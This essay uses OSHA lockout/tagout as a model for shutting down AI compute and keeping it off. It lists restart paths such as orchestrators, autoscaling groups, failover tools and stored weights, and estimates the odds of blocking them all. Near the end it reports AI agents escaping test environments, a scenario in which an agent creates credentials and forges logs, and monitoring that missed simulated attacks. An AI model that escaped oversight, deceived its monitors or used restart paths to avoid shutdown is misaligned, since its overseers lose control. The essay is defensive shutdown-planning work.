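# Lockout/tagout as a model for shutting down AI compute and keeping it off

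## What lockout/tagout is and how it differs from an emergency stop

After a company stops an AI system, it needs a way to keep the system stopped, and outsiders need a way to know that it is still off. Industry has long faced the first problem with machines that people have to reach inside, and it uses lockout/tagout to address it. Workers cut a machine off from its energy sources, lock and label the cut-off points, and test that the machine is de-energized before anyone works on it.

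The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, has required lockout/tagout in the United States since January 1990 under a rule issued in 1989, 29 CFR 1910.147. OSHA's review of the rule, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000), estimated that it covered about 3.3 million workers in a million firms. The rule applies when someone services or maintains a machine and an unexpected start, or a release of stored energy, could hurt them. It does not cover construction, agriculture, oil and gas drilling, or most normal production.

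### What there is to switch off

Current AI models run on AI chips, processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Thousands of them sit together in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network links. The chips are used for training and inference. In training, software uses a large body of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well, which can take weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Training produces a file of those numbers, called the weights, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. Training software also saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished state, so that a run can resume after a crash, and the run can resume from the same copies after a deliberate stop.

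Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, companies that own data centres and let customers use the machines remotely. Customers and the provider's staff start, stop and move work through software called the control plane. Much of this is automatic. For example, when a server fails, the control plane may restart its work on another. Suppose a developer serves one model on 24,000 AI chips at three providers (12,000, 8,000 and 4,000) and stores copies of the weights in nine places. Stopping the largest provider's chips leaves half the capacity running. Even if all 24,000 chips are stopped, someone with access to any of the nine copies could start the model again, at these providers or at a fourth.

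### The procedure on one machine

A hydraulic press is a good first example because it holds several kinds of energy at once. An electric motor drives a pump, the pump pushes oil into a cylinder, and the cylinder raises and lowers a heavy ram. An accumulator, a tank of oil under pressure, can move the ram for a while with the motor off. Gravity can pull the ram down even with no oil pressure.

OSHA's rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, distinguishes between authorised and affected employees. An authorised employee, such as the fitter who repairs the press, locks or tags the machine in order to service it. An affected employee, such as the press operator, runs the machine or works in the area where it is being serviced. Only authorised employees may apply the locks.

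1. The fitter prepares. Before anyone turns the press off, the fitter must know what kinds of energy it holds, how much, what harm they could do and how to control them.
2. The fitter or the employer tells the affected employees that the press is about to go under lockout.
3. Someone shuts the press down in the normal, orderly way, so that the stop does not create a new hazard.
4. The fitter isolates it, which means finding and operating every isolation point, the places where a person can physically cut the supply. Here these are the main electrical disconnect switch and the valve on the hydraulic line.
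5. The fitter puts a lock on each isolation point to hold it in the off position, with a marking that shows whose lock it is.
6. The fitter deals with stored energy by bleeding the accumulator and lowering the ram or propping it on a safety block. If pressure could build up again, the checking has to continue until the work is over or the possibility has gone.
7. The fitter verifies that the press is dead.
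8. The work takes place. If the fitter needs power for a test, people and tools must first be clear of the press. Afterwards the fitter isolates and locks it again.
9. The fitter releases the press: checks that it is intact and that tools and people are out of the way, removes the locks, and makes sure that the affected employees know before anyone starts it.

Outsiders to the practice tend to underrate the seventh step, verification. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the rule, explained that workers may verify isolation by trying to start the machine, testing the circuit with a voltmeter, or checking that switches are off and coasting parts have stopped. OSHA expected that workers would often need a combination of these checks. A failed attempt to start a press doesn't prove that it is isolated, because the start button may be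 broken.

The rule lets employers skip the written procedure for a machine that has a single, readily identified energy source, no stored energy, and a single lock that disables it completely, as long as some further conditions hold. The model on 24,000 chips would not qualify, because it has three suppliers of computing power and nine stored copies, and no one person could hang a lock that covers them all.

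The rule gives outsiders only limited assurance that a machine is off. Fitters verify isolation to protect themselves. At least once a year, another authorised employee must inspect how people use the procedure, and the employer must certify that the inspection took place. OSHA's inspectors may visit, but nobody from outside has to confirm on the day that a particular machine is off. When contractors do the work, they and the host company must tell each other about their procedures. OSHA's enforcement manual, *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), describes a contractor who opens a boiler pipeline without checking it, believing that the host company has already relieved the pressure. The contractor's workers are injured. OSHA reads the rule as requiring each employer to protect its own workers. Three cloud providers would make the same mistake as the contractor if each relied on another's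 word instead of checking for itself that the compute was off.

The US lockout/tagout rule sets steps for releasing a machine back to service, but it does not require anyone to sign a permit before restart. Signed permits belong to permit-to-work systems, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive describes in its guidance HSG250, with companion guidance on isolating plant in HSG253. American employers use permits as well, and OSHA accepts signatures on a work permit as one way of recording which members of a crew a group lockout protects. Those signatures do not establish that the conditions for a restart have been met. This matters for AI because a repair has an obvious end, when the work is finished and the fitter's hands are out of the press, but there is no comparable sign that a model is ready to restart after its developer stopped it for behaving dangerously. Somebody therefore has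 to write down the conditions for restarting it.

### Locks and tags

A lock physically holds an isolation point in the off position, while a tag is a label warning people to leave it there. Under OSHA's rule, a lock must be strong enough that removing it takes excessive force or an unusual technique, such as bolt cutters. A tag carries a warning such as "Do Not Operate", and its fastening must withstand at least 50 pounds of force. Both must show who put them on.

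Employers may use a tag instead of a lock in two situations. The first is when the isolation point cannot take a lock, in which case they must use a tag. This situation is becoming less common, because since January 1990 employers have had to make sure that isolation points on new or substantially rebuilt machines can accept a lock. The second is when the isolation point can take a lock but the employer can demonstrate that tagging is equally safe. The employer must then hang the tag where the lock would have gone and add another physical safeguard, such as removing a circuit element, opening a second disconnect or taking the handle off a valve. Workers who use tags must also learn their limits, including that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

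A death at a power plant shows the danger of using a tag without a lock. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace safety, describes it in *Preventing Worker Deaths from Uncontrolled Release of Electrical, Mechanical, and Other Types* (1999). A 53-year-old wireman and two co-workers, all contractors, were wiping down electrical compartments. Someone had tripped and tagged the circuit breaker that fed the compartments but had not locked it, which the plant's procedures allowed. Plant staff then energised the equipment without the crew's knowledge. The wireman touched two live terminals at 6,900 volts and died.

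A "do not restart" note on a cloud account is a tag in this sense. Even if the note is clear and everyone intends to obey it, a single command can still restart the compute.

### Why a push button does not count

OSHA defines an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a manually operated circuit breaker, a disconnect switch, a line valve or a block. The definition excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices. This exclusion is the part of the rule most directly relevant to computers.

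The reason lies in how a motor gets its power. Electricity reaches the motor through the power circuit. A separate control circuit, with the buttons and interlocks on it, operates a relay that opens or closes the power circuit. Pressing "stop" tells the relay to open, and the supply remains live right up to the relay. So an employer who fits a lockable cover over the start button has locked the instruction and left the energy where it was. In its enforcement manual OSHA lists seven ways in which the motor can start anyway:

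- a colleague opens the relay's enclosure and closes it by hand;
- the button malfunctions;
- the relay fails, for instance because a surge of current has welded its contacts shut;
- a loose wire touches the conduit or the enclosure;
- two wires short together inside a damaged conduit;
- water, dirt or metal particles bridge the control circuit;
- ice, grease or debris jams the button in the closed position.

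Only the first involves a person. OSHA treats programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run many machines, the same way, and its reasons include program errors, component failures and electrical surges.

Read strictly, this would rule out almost every method a cloud customer has for stopping work. An instruction to shut down the model on 12,000 chips is a message to the control plane. The chips still have power, the weights are still in storage, and a second message can reverse the first. The failures would differ from those in the list (an automatic recovery script instead of a welded contact), but the stop and start commands still travel along the same path, so anyone or anything that can use that path can undo the stop.

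OSHA has made an exception to this exclusion. In 1998 it accepted a safety disconnect system at Procter & Gamble as equivalent to an isolating device, after a failure analysis showed that the system reliably kept electricity from the machines. The approval covered only that system, used within its stated limits, and OSHA now expects other employers to apply for a variance case by case. A provider that wanted its software controls to count as isolation would need a similar argument about how those controls fail.

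OSHA may also soon change which devices it accepts for lockout/tagout. OSHA (2019) asked for information on control-circuit devices while restating that they do not comply with the standard. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the agency planned, as of July 2026, to publish a proposed rule by November that would probably cover computer-based controls. The Department of Labor reasoned that such devices may have become safer since 1989. If OSHA does accept some of them, the evidence of reliability it requires will be the part of interest for AI.

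### What an emergency stop does

An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine quickly. The familiar form is a large red button within the operator's reach, designed so that anyone can press it without training or a key. On many machines the button stays down until someone twists or pulls it out, which usually anyone can do, and then the ordinary start control works again.

On the press, the emergency stop would halt the ram within moments, but it might well leave the disconnect switch closed, the accumulator full and the ram raised. No one has identified the energy sources, put their name on a lock or tag, or tried to start the press to check that it stays off. OSHA also does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for a guard. Its enforcement manual cites an industry standard under which stop and emergency stop devices are not safeguarding devices, because they neither prevent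 nor detect access to a hazard. They are useful additions to other protection.

Most proposals for an AI "kill switch", in bills and elsewhere, resemble an emergency stop. They focus on halting a model promptly, and much less on keeping it halted. When a model is doing damage, a prompt halt should come before a nine-step isolation, just as it should when a worker's sleeve is caught in the rollers. But suppose the developer in the example presses such a switch and all 24,000 chips stop serving the model. The nine copies of the weights are still in place, the accounts at three providers still work, and any automatic recovery process that the switch did not reach may treat the stop as a fault and restart the model.

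Factories have had accidents much like that last one. NIOSH describes a janitorial worker at a hospital laundry who propped open the door of an industrial dryer and climbed in to scrape melted plastic off the drum. The open door stopped the dryer and lit an error light on the control panel of the automated line. A co-worker misread the light and restarted the system. The conveyor delivered 200 pounds of wet laundry, which knocked out the prop and shut the worker inside, and the drying cycle began automatically. The worker died of burns and head injuries. The dryer was off when the worker climbed in, but nothing kept it off once the automated line restarted.

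Lockout is therefore the right comparison for keeping AI compute off, but the two cases differ in three ways. First, an industrial lock mainly guards against mistakes. A determined person could defeat it with bolt cutters, which is acceptable under the rule because hardly anyone in a factory wants to start a machine with a colleague inside. A stopped AI system, however, may be worth a great deal of money to the people who could restart it. Second, the fitter holds the key because the lock protects the fitter's own body, and a data centre offers no equally clear reason to give the key to a particular person. Third, stored information is harder to deal with than stored energy. A gauge shows when an accumulator is empty, but there is no similar way to confirm that nobody has kept another copy of a file.

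### The evidence from factories

How well lockout works in industry is less certain than its reputation suggests. OSHA forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries serious enough to cause lost workdays and 31,900 less serious ones. It estimated from several studies that failure to control hazardous energy accounted for 7.1 per cent of deaths and 2 per cent of non-fatal accidents in general industry. It then applied those shares to accident levels for 1984 and assumed that the rule would prevent 85 per cent of the resulting totals. This implies roughly 144 deaths a year from uncontrolled hazardous energy, out of some 2,000 deaths overall. The shares were uncertain, and OSHA conceded that its numbers were probably too low. The car workers' union, the UAW, put the figure among its own members at 26 per cent of deaths.

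Ten years on, OSHA reported that the rule was working. Union data showed lockout-related deaths in the car industry falling by 20 per cent a year between 1989 and 1997, and a 55 per cent reduction at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997. Neither is strong evidence that the rule worked. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s control of hazardous energy* that the car figures covered only years after the rule, and the steel figures gave lockout deaths only as a share of all deaths.

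The most careful test of the rule is a study by Bulzacchelli and colleagues. Official statistics do not record lockout deaths separately, so they used deaths involving machinery in US manufacturing from 1980 to 2001 as a proxy. The death rate barely moved before 1990 and then fell by 4.59 per cent a year. In construction, which the rule does not cover, the rate of machinery deaths fell by 4.53 per cent a year over the same period. After adjusting for the economy and the make-up of the workforce, they estimated that the rule increased deaths by 0.05 per 100,000 full-time workers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a decrease of 0.14 to an increase of 0.25. They found no sign that the rule had lowered deaths beyond the general trend.

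The null result does not show that lockout fails. By its own estimate, the study had only a 50 to 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as OSHA had predicted. It also suggests a plausible reason for the result, which is that some employers were locking out machines before the law required it and others did not comply afterwards. The study tested the effect of the legal requirement, not of lockout itself.

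Accident reports support that reading. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reviews OSHA's summaries of 592 fatal incidents from 1984 to 1997, which killed 624 people. Nobody had attempted lockout in 348 of the incidents (58.8 per cent). An attempt failed through human error in 31, and only seven resulted from mechanical failure despite energy control procedures. (A later NIOSH leaflet mistakenly gives 348 as the total number of cases.) The share with no attempt hardly changed when the rule came in, from 59.6 per cent before 1990 to 57.2 per cent after. However, the summaries were too vague to classify a quarter of the incidents, and records of deaths alone cannot show how often lockout was tried and worked.

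Between 1982 and 1997, NIOSH investigated 152 deaths during installation, maintenance, service or repair work. It attributed 124 (82 per cent) to a failure to de-energise the equipment completely or to block or drain its energy, 17 (11 per cent) to a failure to lock and tag the isolation points afterwards, and 11 (7 per cent) to a failure to verify that the equipment was de-energised before starting work. The programme ran in only 20 states, so these are not national proportions. NIOSH's *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death* updates the count to 2006 and shows a similar pattern across 185 deaths, with incomplete de-energising a factor in 142 and missing locks or tags in 31.

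The word "completely" matters in NIOSH's largest category because a machine can still kill when only some of its energy sources are isolated. One millwright in the update died while welding new metal onto the worn feed rolls of a debarker, a machine that strips bark from logs. Making the machine safe required disconnecting and locking six electrical sources and one pneumatic source, then bleeding the air lines. The millwright locked only two of the electrical sources, which gave no protection. The automatic control system stayed live, and the rolls cycled and closed on the millwright's head. The employer had given general lockout training, but its procedures did not say where the disconnects for that machine were. Similarly, a developer who isolated two of three providers would still have a model running on 4,000 chips.

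A worker can follow the lockout steps and still be hurt if they don't know every way power reaches the machine. One of the studies behind the 1989 rule was a government survey of 833 workers injured while servicing equipment. Of these, 653 had not turned the equipment off, and two were hurt after it had been locked out. According to OSHA, one of those two lockouts failed because the lock was on the wrong power line, and the other because someone had spliced a second line into the wiring beyond the lock.

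Compliance is still patchy. In fiscal 2025 OSHA cited employers for 2,562 violations of the lockout rule, the fourth-highest total for any of its standards, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025*. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s Top 10* breaks down the preliminary count of 2,177, in which 675 violations concern energy control procedures, 422 training and communication, and 345 periodic inspections. These three duties, which an employer has to meet before anyone applies a lock, account for about two thirds of the preliminary count.

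## Listing everything that runs the system and everything that could restart it

The first step in OSHA's sequence is to find out what energy the machine holds. For AI compute, the equivalent is to list what the system needs to run and every restart path, meaning any way that people or automation could start the workload again after it stops. Restart paths are harder to list because many of them do nothing until something stops.

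If there is time, the operator should write the inventory before the shutdown, because cloud software, unlike an industrial press, often reacts to being switched off and may start the same work somewhere else. In an emergency, the operator has to stop the system first and then write the inventory while watching for restarts.

### Energy sources and their counterparts

OSHA's definition of an energy source covers electrical, mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic, chemical and thermal energy, and anything else that can move or heat a machine. Only electricity has a literal counterpart in running a model, so the table matches the rest by function.

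| On the press | AI counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical supply | Electricity for servers and cooling | Batteries and generators can keep servers on after the grid supply stops. A cut may also stop other customers' work. |
| Motor and pump | AI chips | The press has one motor. A model can run on any suitable chips, including chips its developer has not rented yet. |
| Hydraulic and air lines | Network links, which carry requests, results and files | A pipe runs between two fixed ends. Network traffic can often take another route when one link closes. |
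| Control circuit and start button | Control plane | A start button cannot bring in a new motor. A control plane can rent new chips. |
| Key to the control panel | Credentials, such as passwords and the access keys that programs use | Anyone who can read a credential can copy it, and many people and programs may hold the same one. |
| Stored energy, such as oil under pressure or a raised ram | Weights and checkpoints | A fitter can drain an accumulator. Copying a file leaves the original intact, and deleting one copy leaves the others. |

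The cloud control plane and the credentials for it belong in the inventory, because a person with working credentials can use the control plane to rent other servers and run the model there while the original chips stay off. On a press, by contrast, the control circuit and the key cannot start the machine once the disconnect switch is open.

### Weights and checkpoints as stored energy

Draining an accumulator works because it removes the oil from the tank. Copying a file of model weights to a new place leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well. Running the model doesn't use up the file either. An accumulator may hold enough pressure for a few strokes of the ram, but one file of weights can start as many replicas (running copies of the model) as there are chips to hold them.

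The inventory has to record where the weights are and where they have been, because anyone who could read the file could have copied it. Storage logs can help if logging was on before the copying happened. Copies that have already left the known providers have to be handled separately.

Checkpoints resemble pressure that builds up again, because a training program saves a new one at intervals and backup software may then copy it elsewhere. The person isolating a training run should therefore list and stop whatever writes or copies checkpoints. A checkpoint also contains the model's weights from when it was saved, so someone could serve a partly trained model from it.

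Stopping a server clears its working memory but usually leaves its storage alone. According to *Stopping an Amazon RDS DB instance temporarily*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a stopped database on Amazon's cloud loses what was in memory but keeps its storage volumes, data and settings. Stopping a model has much the same effect. The weights are cleared from the chips but remain in storage, ready to load.

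Deleting every stored copy of the weights would be the closest equivalent to draining the accumulator. But the developer may need the weights to find out why the model misbehaved, and deleting the known copies doesn't rule out others. It often makes more sense to keep the file and prevent its use, just as the fitter props up a ram that cannot be lowered.

### Software that restores a declared state

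Large services rely on an orchestrator, software that places work on servers and keeps it running. The operator declares what should be running, such as 750 replicas of a program, and the orchestrator corrects any difference between that and what is actually running. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source orchestrator, groups programs into units called pods. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet*, the component that keeps the number of pods steady replaces any that are "deleted or terminated for any reason". If an operator kills all 750 pods, Kubernetes starts 750 new ones.

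One command lists the ReplicaSets in a cluster and shows how many pods each should have and how many it has. Each pod's record also lists its owner, so an operator can trace a running pod back to whatever keeps replacing it. The owner is usually a ReplicaSet that belongs to a higher-level object called a Deployment, and the operator should set the number of pods to zero in the Deployment. One option for deleting a ReplicaSet leaves its pods running, and a later ReplicaSet with a matching selector will adopt them. Investigators can make a similar mistake by relabeling a pod to set it aside for study, because Kubernetes then starts a replacement and one more pod is running than before.

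The declared number of replicas may come from outside the cluster. Argo CD, for example, copies settings into Kubernetes from Git, a system for storing successive versions of files. It has a self-heal option, off by default, that resets the live cluster to match Git whenever the two differ. With this option on, an operator who sets the number of replicas to zero in the cluster will see the old number return. Emptying the Git folder may not help either, because by default Argo CD's automatic sync will not leave an application with no resources, as a protection against mistakes. The operator should turn off automatic sync first and then set the number to zero in both Git and the cluster.

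Two such tools can also work against each other. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes a cluster in which an autoscaler, which adjusts the number of replicas to demand, had a minimum of two, while the settings that Argo CD restored specified one replica. Each tool undid the other's change, so pods stopped and started in an endless cycle. An operator who had found only one of the two settings would have predicted the wrong number of replicas.

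### Autoscaling groups

Cloud providers offer similar automation for whole servers. An AWS customer can put rented servers in an Auto Scaling group, which AWS keeps at a set size called the desired capacity. According to AWS's *Health checks for instances in an Auto Scaling group*, the service launches a replacement even when a user has terminated a server by hand. The same happens when a user stops or reboots a server, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot unhealthy instances in Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, which recommends putting the server on standby first. According to the same page, when a customer's reserved block of machine learning capacity runs out and AWS terminates the servers, the group tries to launch new ones, so the customer should lower the desired capacity beforehand.

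The groups appear in a list in the AWS console, and AWS's *Suspend processes* explains how to switch off parts of a group's automation. AWS's *How suspended processes affect other processes* says that suspending the Launch process prevents new servers from starting in response to alarms, schedules, rebalancing or failed health checks. If only the Terminate process is suspended, the group can grow to 10 per cent above its maximum size, because rebalancing may then start new servers without removing old ones.

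An operator would therefore suspend Launch first, terminate the servers, and then lower the group's minimum and desired capacity to zero. The last step guards against a restart if someone later resumes Launch, because AWS then immediately replaces any unhealthy servers it terminated during the suspension.

### Failover to another region or cloud

Failover software moves work elsewhere when the original location fails. One example is SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running AI jobs on several clouds. According to SkyPilot's *Managed Jobs*, when a server crashes or a provider takes it back, the tool removes what is left of the job's cluster, rents a new one in another region and restarts the job. If it cannot find free capacity, it tries other clusters, regions and clouds indefinitely. If a provider cuts off chips for safety reasons, such a tool may respond as it would to broken hardware and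 restart the job at another provider.

Cancelling the job through SkyPilot ends it, but if someone only deletes the servers underneath it, SkyPilot relaunches the job. If a launch fails because the cloud credentials do not work, SkyPilot marks the job as failed and does not retry.

To find these jobs, an operator lists SkyPilot's job queue. The command shows only 50 jobs unless the operator requests all of them, so a hurried inventory could miss some. By default, where the server supports it, SkyPilot also gives each job credentials to launch more jobs, which makes every running job a possible restart path. SkyPilot revokes the credentials when the job finishes, and an operator can disable the feature.

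Providers also move individual requests between data centres. Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that gives customers access to AI models, and AWS can choose automatically which region, or cluster of data centres, processes each request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) announced worldwide routing for one commercial model. A customer can look up the regions on a route with a single command. AWS never changes the list for a route confined to one geography, such as the EU, but it adds to its global lists as it opens new regions, so a customer's copy of a global list may go out of date.

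A customer can disable such a route with an organisation-wide policy. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, if the policy blocks any one region on the list, requests through that route fail, even if the other regions are still allowed. This helps someone trying to stop a model, but the policy applies only to that customer's accounts, so other customers can keep using the same model.

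### Schedules

In Kubernetes, a CronJob launches a task on a schedule. Platform9's *How to Suspend All Kubernetes CronJobs* gives a short script that finds and suspends every CronJob in a cluster. Suspension does not affect tasks that have already started. According to Cronitor's *Kubernetes Cron Job Recipes*, when someone lifts the suspension, the missed runs start immediately unless they have passed their deadline.

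A cloud provider may restart a stopped service on its own schedule. AWS restarts a stopped database after seven days so that it does not fall behind on maintenance, and AWS's *Instance shutdown behavior* adds that AWS does not stop the database again afterwards. This restart doesn't directly affect chips that serve a model, but it is a documented case of a stop that expires. An operator should check every service in the inventory for a similar time limit and record any expiry date there.

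### Controllers that can power a server on

Most servers in data centres contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the server remotely. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that a controller with power keeps its capabilities even when the server is shut down. iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware* notes that staff can use the controller to turn the server off and on over a network. A remote command may therefore be enough to restart a server that appears to be off.

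Cloud customers normally cannot see these controllers, so the provider has to list them, usually from its equipment register and the addresses on its management network. The NSA advises putting the controllers on a separate network, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) said organisations often overlook. If they are on a separate network, the provider can block remote commands by cutting that network's links. Removing all power from the rack disables the controllers as well.

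### Who can see what

No single party can write the whole inventory. The developer knows its accounts, schedules and stored files but cannot see the providers' management networks or power supplies. Each provider knows its own equipment but may know little about what a customer runs on it or rents elsewhere. The developer and all three providers in the example would have to combine their lists, and an outsider relying on the combined list would need a way to check it.

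Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can find restart paths. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that owners declare their chips and that inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. The paper is about agreements between states, but inspectors could count a company's chips in the same way. To find restart paths such as a forgotten schedule or a Git folder that restores 750 replicas, they would also need access to the control plane.

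### Training runs and inference services

In a large training run, the chips exchange results continually, so losing some of them normally halts the whole run. Scher and Thiergart expect that, without restrictions on advanced AI development, large runs will take place in a few large data centres, which would keep the list of sites short. They add that a developer trying to evade a ban might spread a run across many smaller groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and the short list would then be misleading.

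A training run is easy to halt and easy to resume. An operator can suspend a batch job in Kubernetes, which then ends the job's active pods and waits until someone reverses the setting (Kubernetes, 2021). Suspending the job is better than killing pods that an orchestrator will replace. Before ending a pod, Kubernetes normally sends a signal that gives the program time to close in an orderly way. A training program may use that time to save a final checkpoint, so an orderly stop can add a file to the inventory. SkyPilot restarts jobs from the beginning unless the program saves and reloads checkpoints, so blocking access to the checkpoints can force an unauthorised restart to repeat weeks of computing.

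An inference service consists of many replicas that work separately. If each replica in the example needs 16 chips, the 24,000 chips run 1,500 replicas, and stopping 99 per cent of them leaves 15 still answering requests. The replicas may also be far apart, since SkyPilot and similar tools can spread one service over several regions and clouds. Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because someone has to know about every running copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre and watching that data centre closely. This is no longer possible in the example, because the weights are already in nine places.

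### The inventory for the example

The developer and its providers might arrive at the following list for the model on 24,000 chips.

| Where | Chips | Replicas | Stored copies of the weights | Other restart paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 12,000 | 750 | 3 (main storage, a second region, a backup) | 7 |
| Provider B | 8,000 | 500 | 2 (main storage, a second region) | 7 |
| Provider C | 4,000 | 250 | 1 (main storage) | 7 |
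| Developer's own storage | none | none | 3 (internal model library, offline backup, final training checkpoint) | none |
| Total | 24,000 | 1,500 | 9 | 21 |

The seven other restart paths at each provider are the orchestrator, the tool that restores settings from Git, the autoscaling group, the failover tool, the scheduled jobs, the remote management controllers, and the people with account credentials. Each stored copy of the weights is also a restart path, bringing the total to thirty paths. A real inventory would be longer, since one provider may run dozens of clusters, each with its own schedules.

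Every line of the inventory should give the item's exact name or address, the person who can disable it, and when someone last confirmed the entry. Without the name, an operator could miss an item, as the millwright at the debarker did. The time matters because control planes change constantly, and an inventory from last month may omit a region that the provider opened last week. The developer should freeze new deployments while people work through the list, and then decide where to cut off each item, from user access down to the power supply.

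### How likely the list is to be complete

An operator who is likely to block any given restart path may still miss one. If the operator finds and blocks each path with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of blocking all *n* paths is *pⁿ*.

Small chances of missing a restart path add up quickly. If, for illustration, the operator has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each of the nine stored copies of the weights, the chance of blocking all nine is 63 per cent (0.95⁹ = 0.63). At 99 per cent each, the chance is 91 per cent. For all thirty restart paths at 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent, so about one attempt in four leaves something open. To have a 99 per cent chance of blocking all thirty, the operator would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of blocking each one.

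The multiplication assumes that closing one path doesn't change the chance of closing another. In practice many paths are linked. Suspending Launch on an AWS group blocks several kinds of automatic restart with one setting, so the operator succeeds or fails on all of them together. One Git folder may hold the settings for all three providers. If nobody remembers that an account exists, the operator will miss every path in it. For a given *p*, links like these raise the chance that every path is closed, but they also mean that a failure leaves several paths open at once.

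Links can also work in the other direction, as when an operator with two hours handles one provider thoroughly and neglects another. Whatever the links, the chance of blocking everything is at most *p* and at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*).

| Restart paths | Chance of blocking each | All blocked, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 63% | 55% | 95% |
| 9 | 99% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
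| 30 | 95% | 21% | 0% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 74% | 70% | 99% |

If the chance of blocking each path is 99 per cent, even the worst case is close to the result for independent failures, so an operator who is careful with each path has less reason to worry about whether failures are independent. Cutting the list from thirty paths to nine also raises the chance of blocking them all from 74 to 91 per cent. Reaching 91 per cent with thirty paths would take 99.7 per cent success on each. Developers can do much of this cutting before any emergency by deleting unused accounts, old schedules and spare copies of the weights.

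An operator can estimate how many paths are missing from its list by having two teams search separately and comparing their results. If one team finds 24 paths, the other finds 25, and 20 appear on both lists, they have found 29 between them. The second team found 20 of the first team's 24, or five sixths. If it also found five sixths of all paths, then its 25 imply a total of about 30, so about one is still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. The estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same paths, which is likely if they work from the same diagrams.

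In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills reached the open internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. Two teams listing connections from the environment's design would both have listed only that permitted connection, so their agreement would not have shown that the list was complete. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), OpenAI has said that its teams saw signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. Staff who see such a sign should reopen the inventory and look for the missing connection.

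## Choosing where to cut, from user access to the power supply

A fitter isolating a press has little choice about where to cut, because the supply runs through one disconnect switch and one valve. A developer that has listed everything running its model has many more options. It can close the model to users, stop the programs that run it or give up its cloud accounts, and its providers can disconnect the network, a rack or a whole building. Cuts near the power supply generally take longer and disturb more people than cuts near the user, but they are harder to reverse. Somebody usually has to visit the site to restore power, whereas a command can restore user access. Cutting the grid connection is an exception, because operators build data centres to keep running without it.

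### Levels and rungs

In November 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide to the options for shutting down AI. It describes "intervention levels" that range from hardware and buildings to the software and communications through which a model acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical means to carry out a shutdown, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

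The level at which an owner cuts doesn't settle how much will stop, because every level offers both narrow and broad actions. On the network, an owner might temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, an owner might disconnect one chip or the entire building. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask where the incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Blocking an account may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has left its test environment without its developer noticing may require several broad cuts by different owners.

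*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published in October by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is more pessimistic. It arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder and gives reasons why each rung may fail.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm that deploys the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
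| 2 | Disconnect the network voluntarily, or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has credentials or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
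| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Many private firms have to act, one missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The original developer cannot shut it down, because the licence gave the developer no control over the firm's machines. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's billing account, and monitoring fails because the agent supplies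 the firm with false logs. Colgan and colleagues point out that such failures are linked, since a capable system could cause several of them by deceiving or persuading the people who would otherwise stop it.

There is already some evidence that the lowest rung is weak. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

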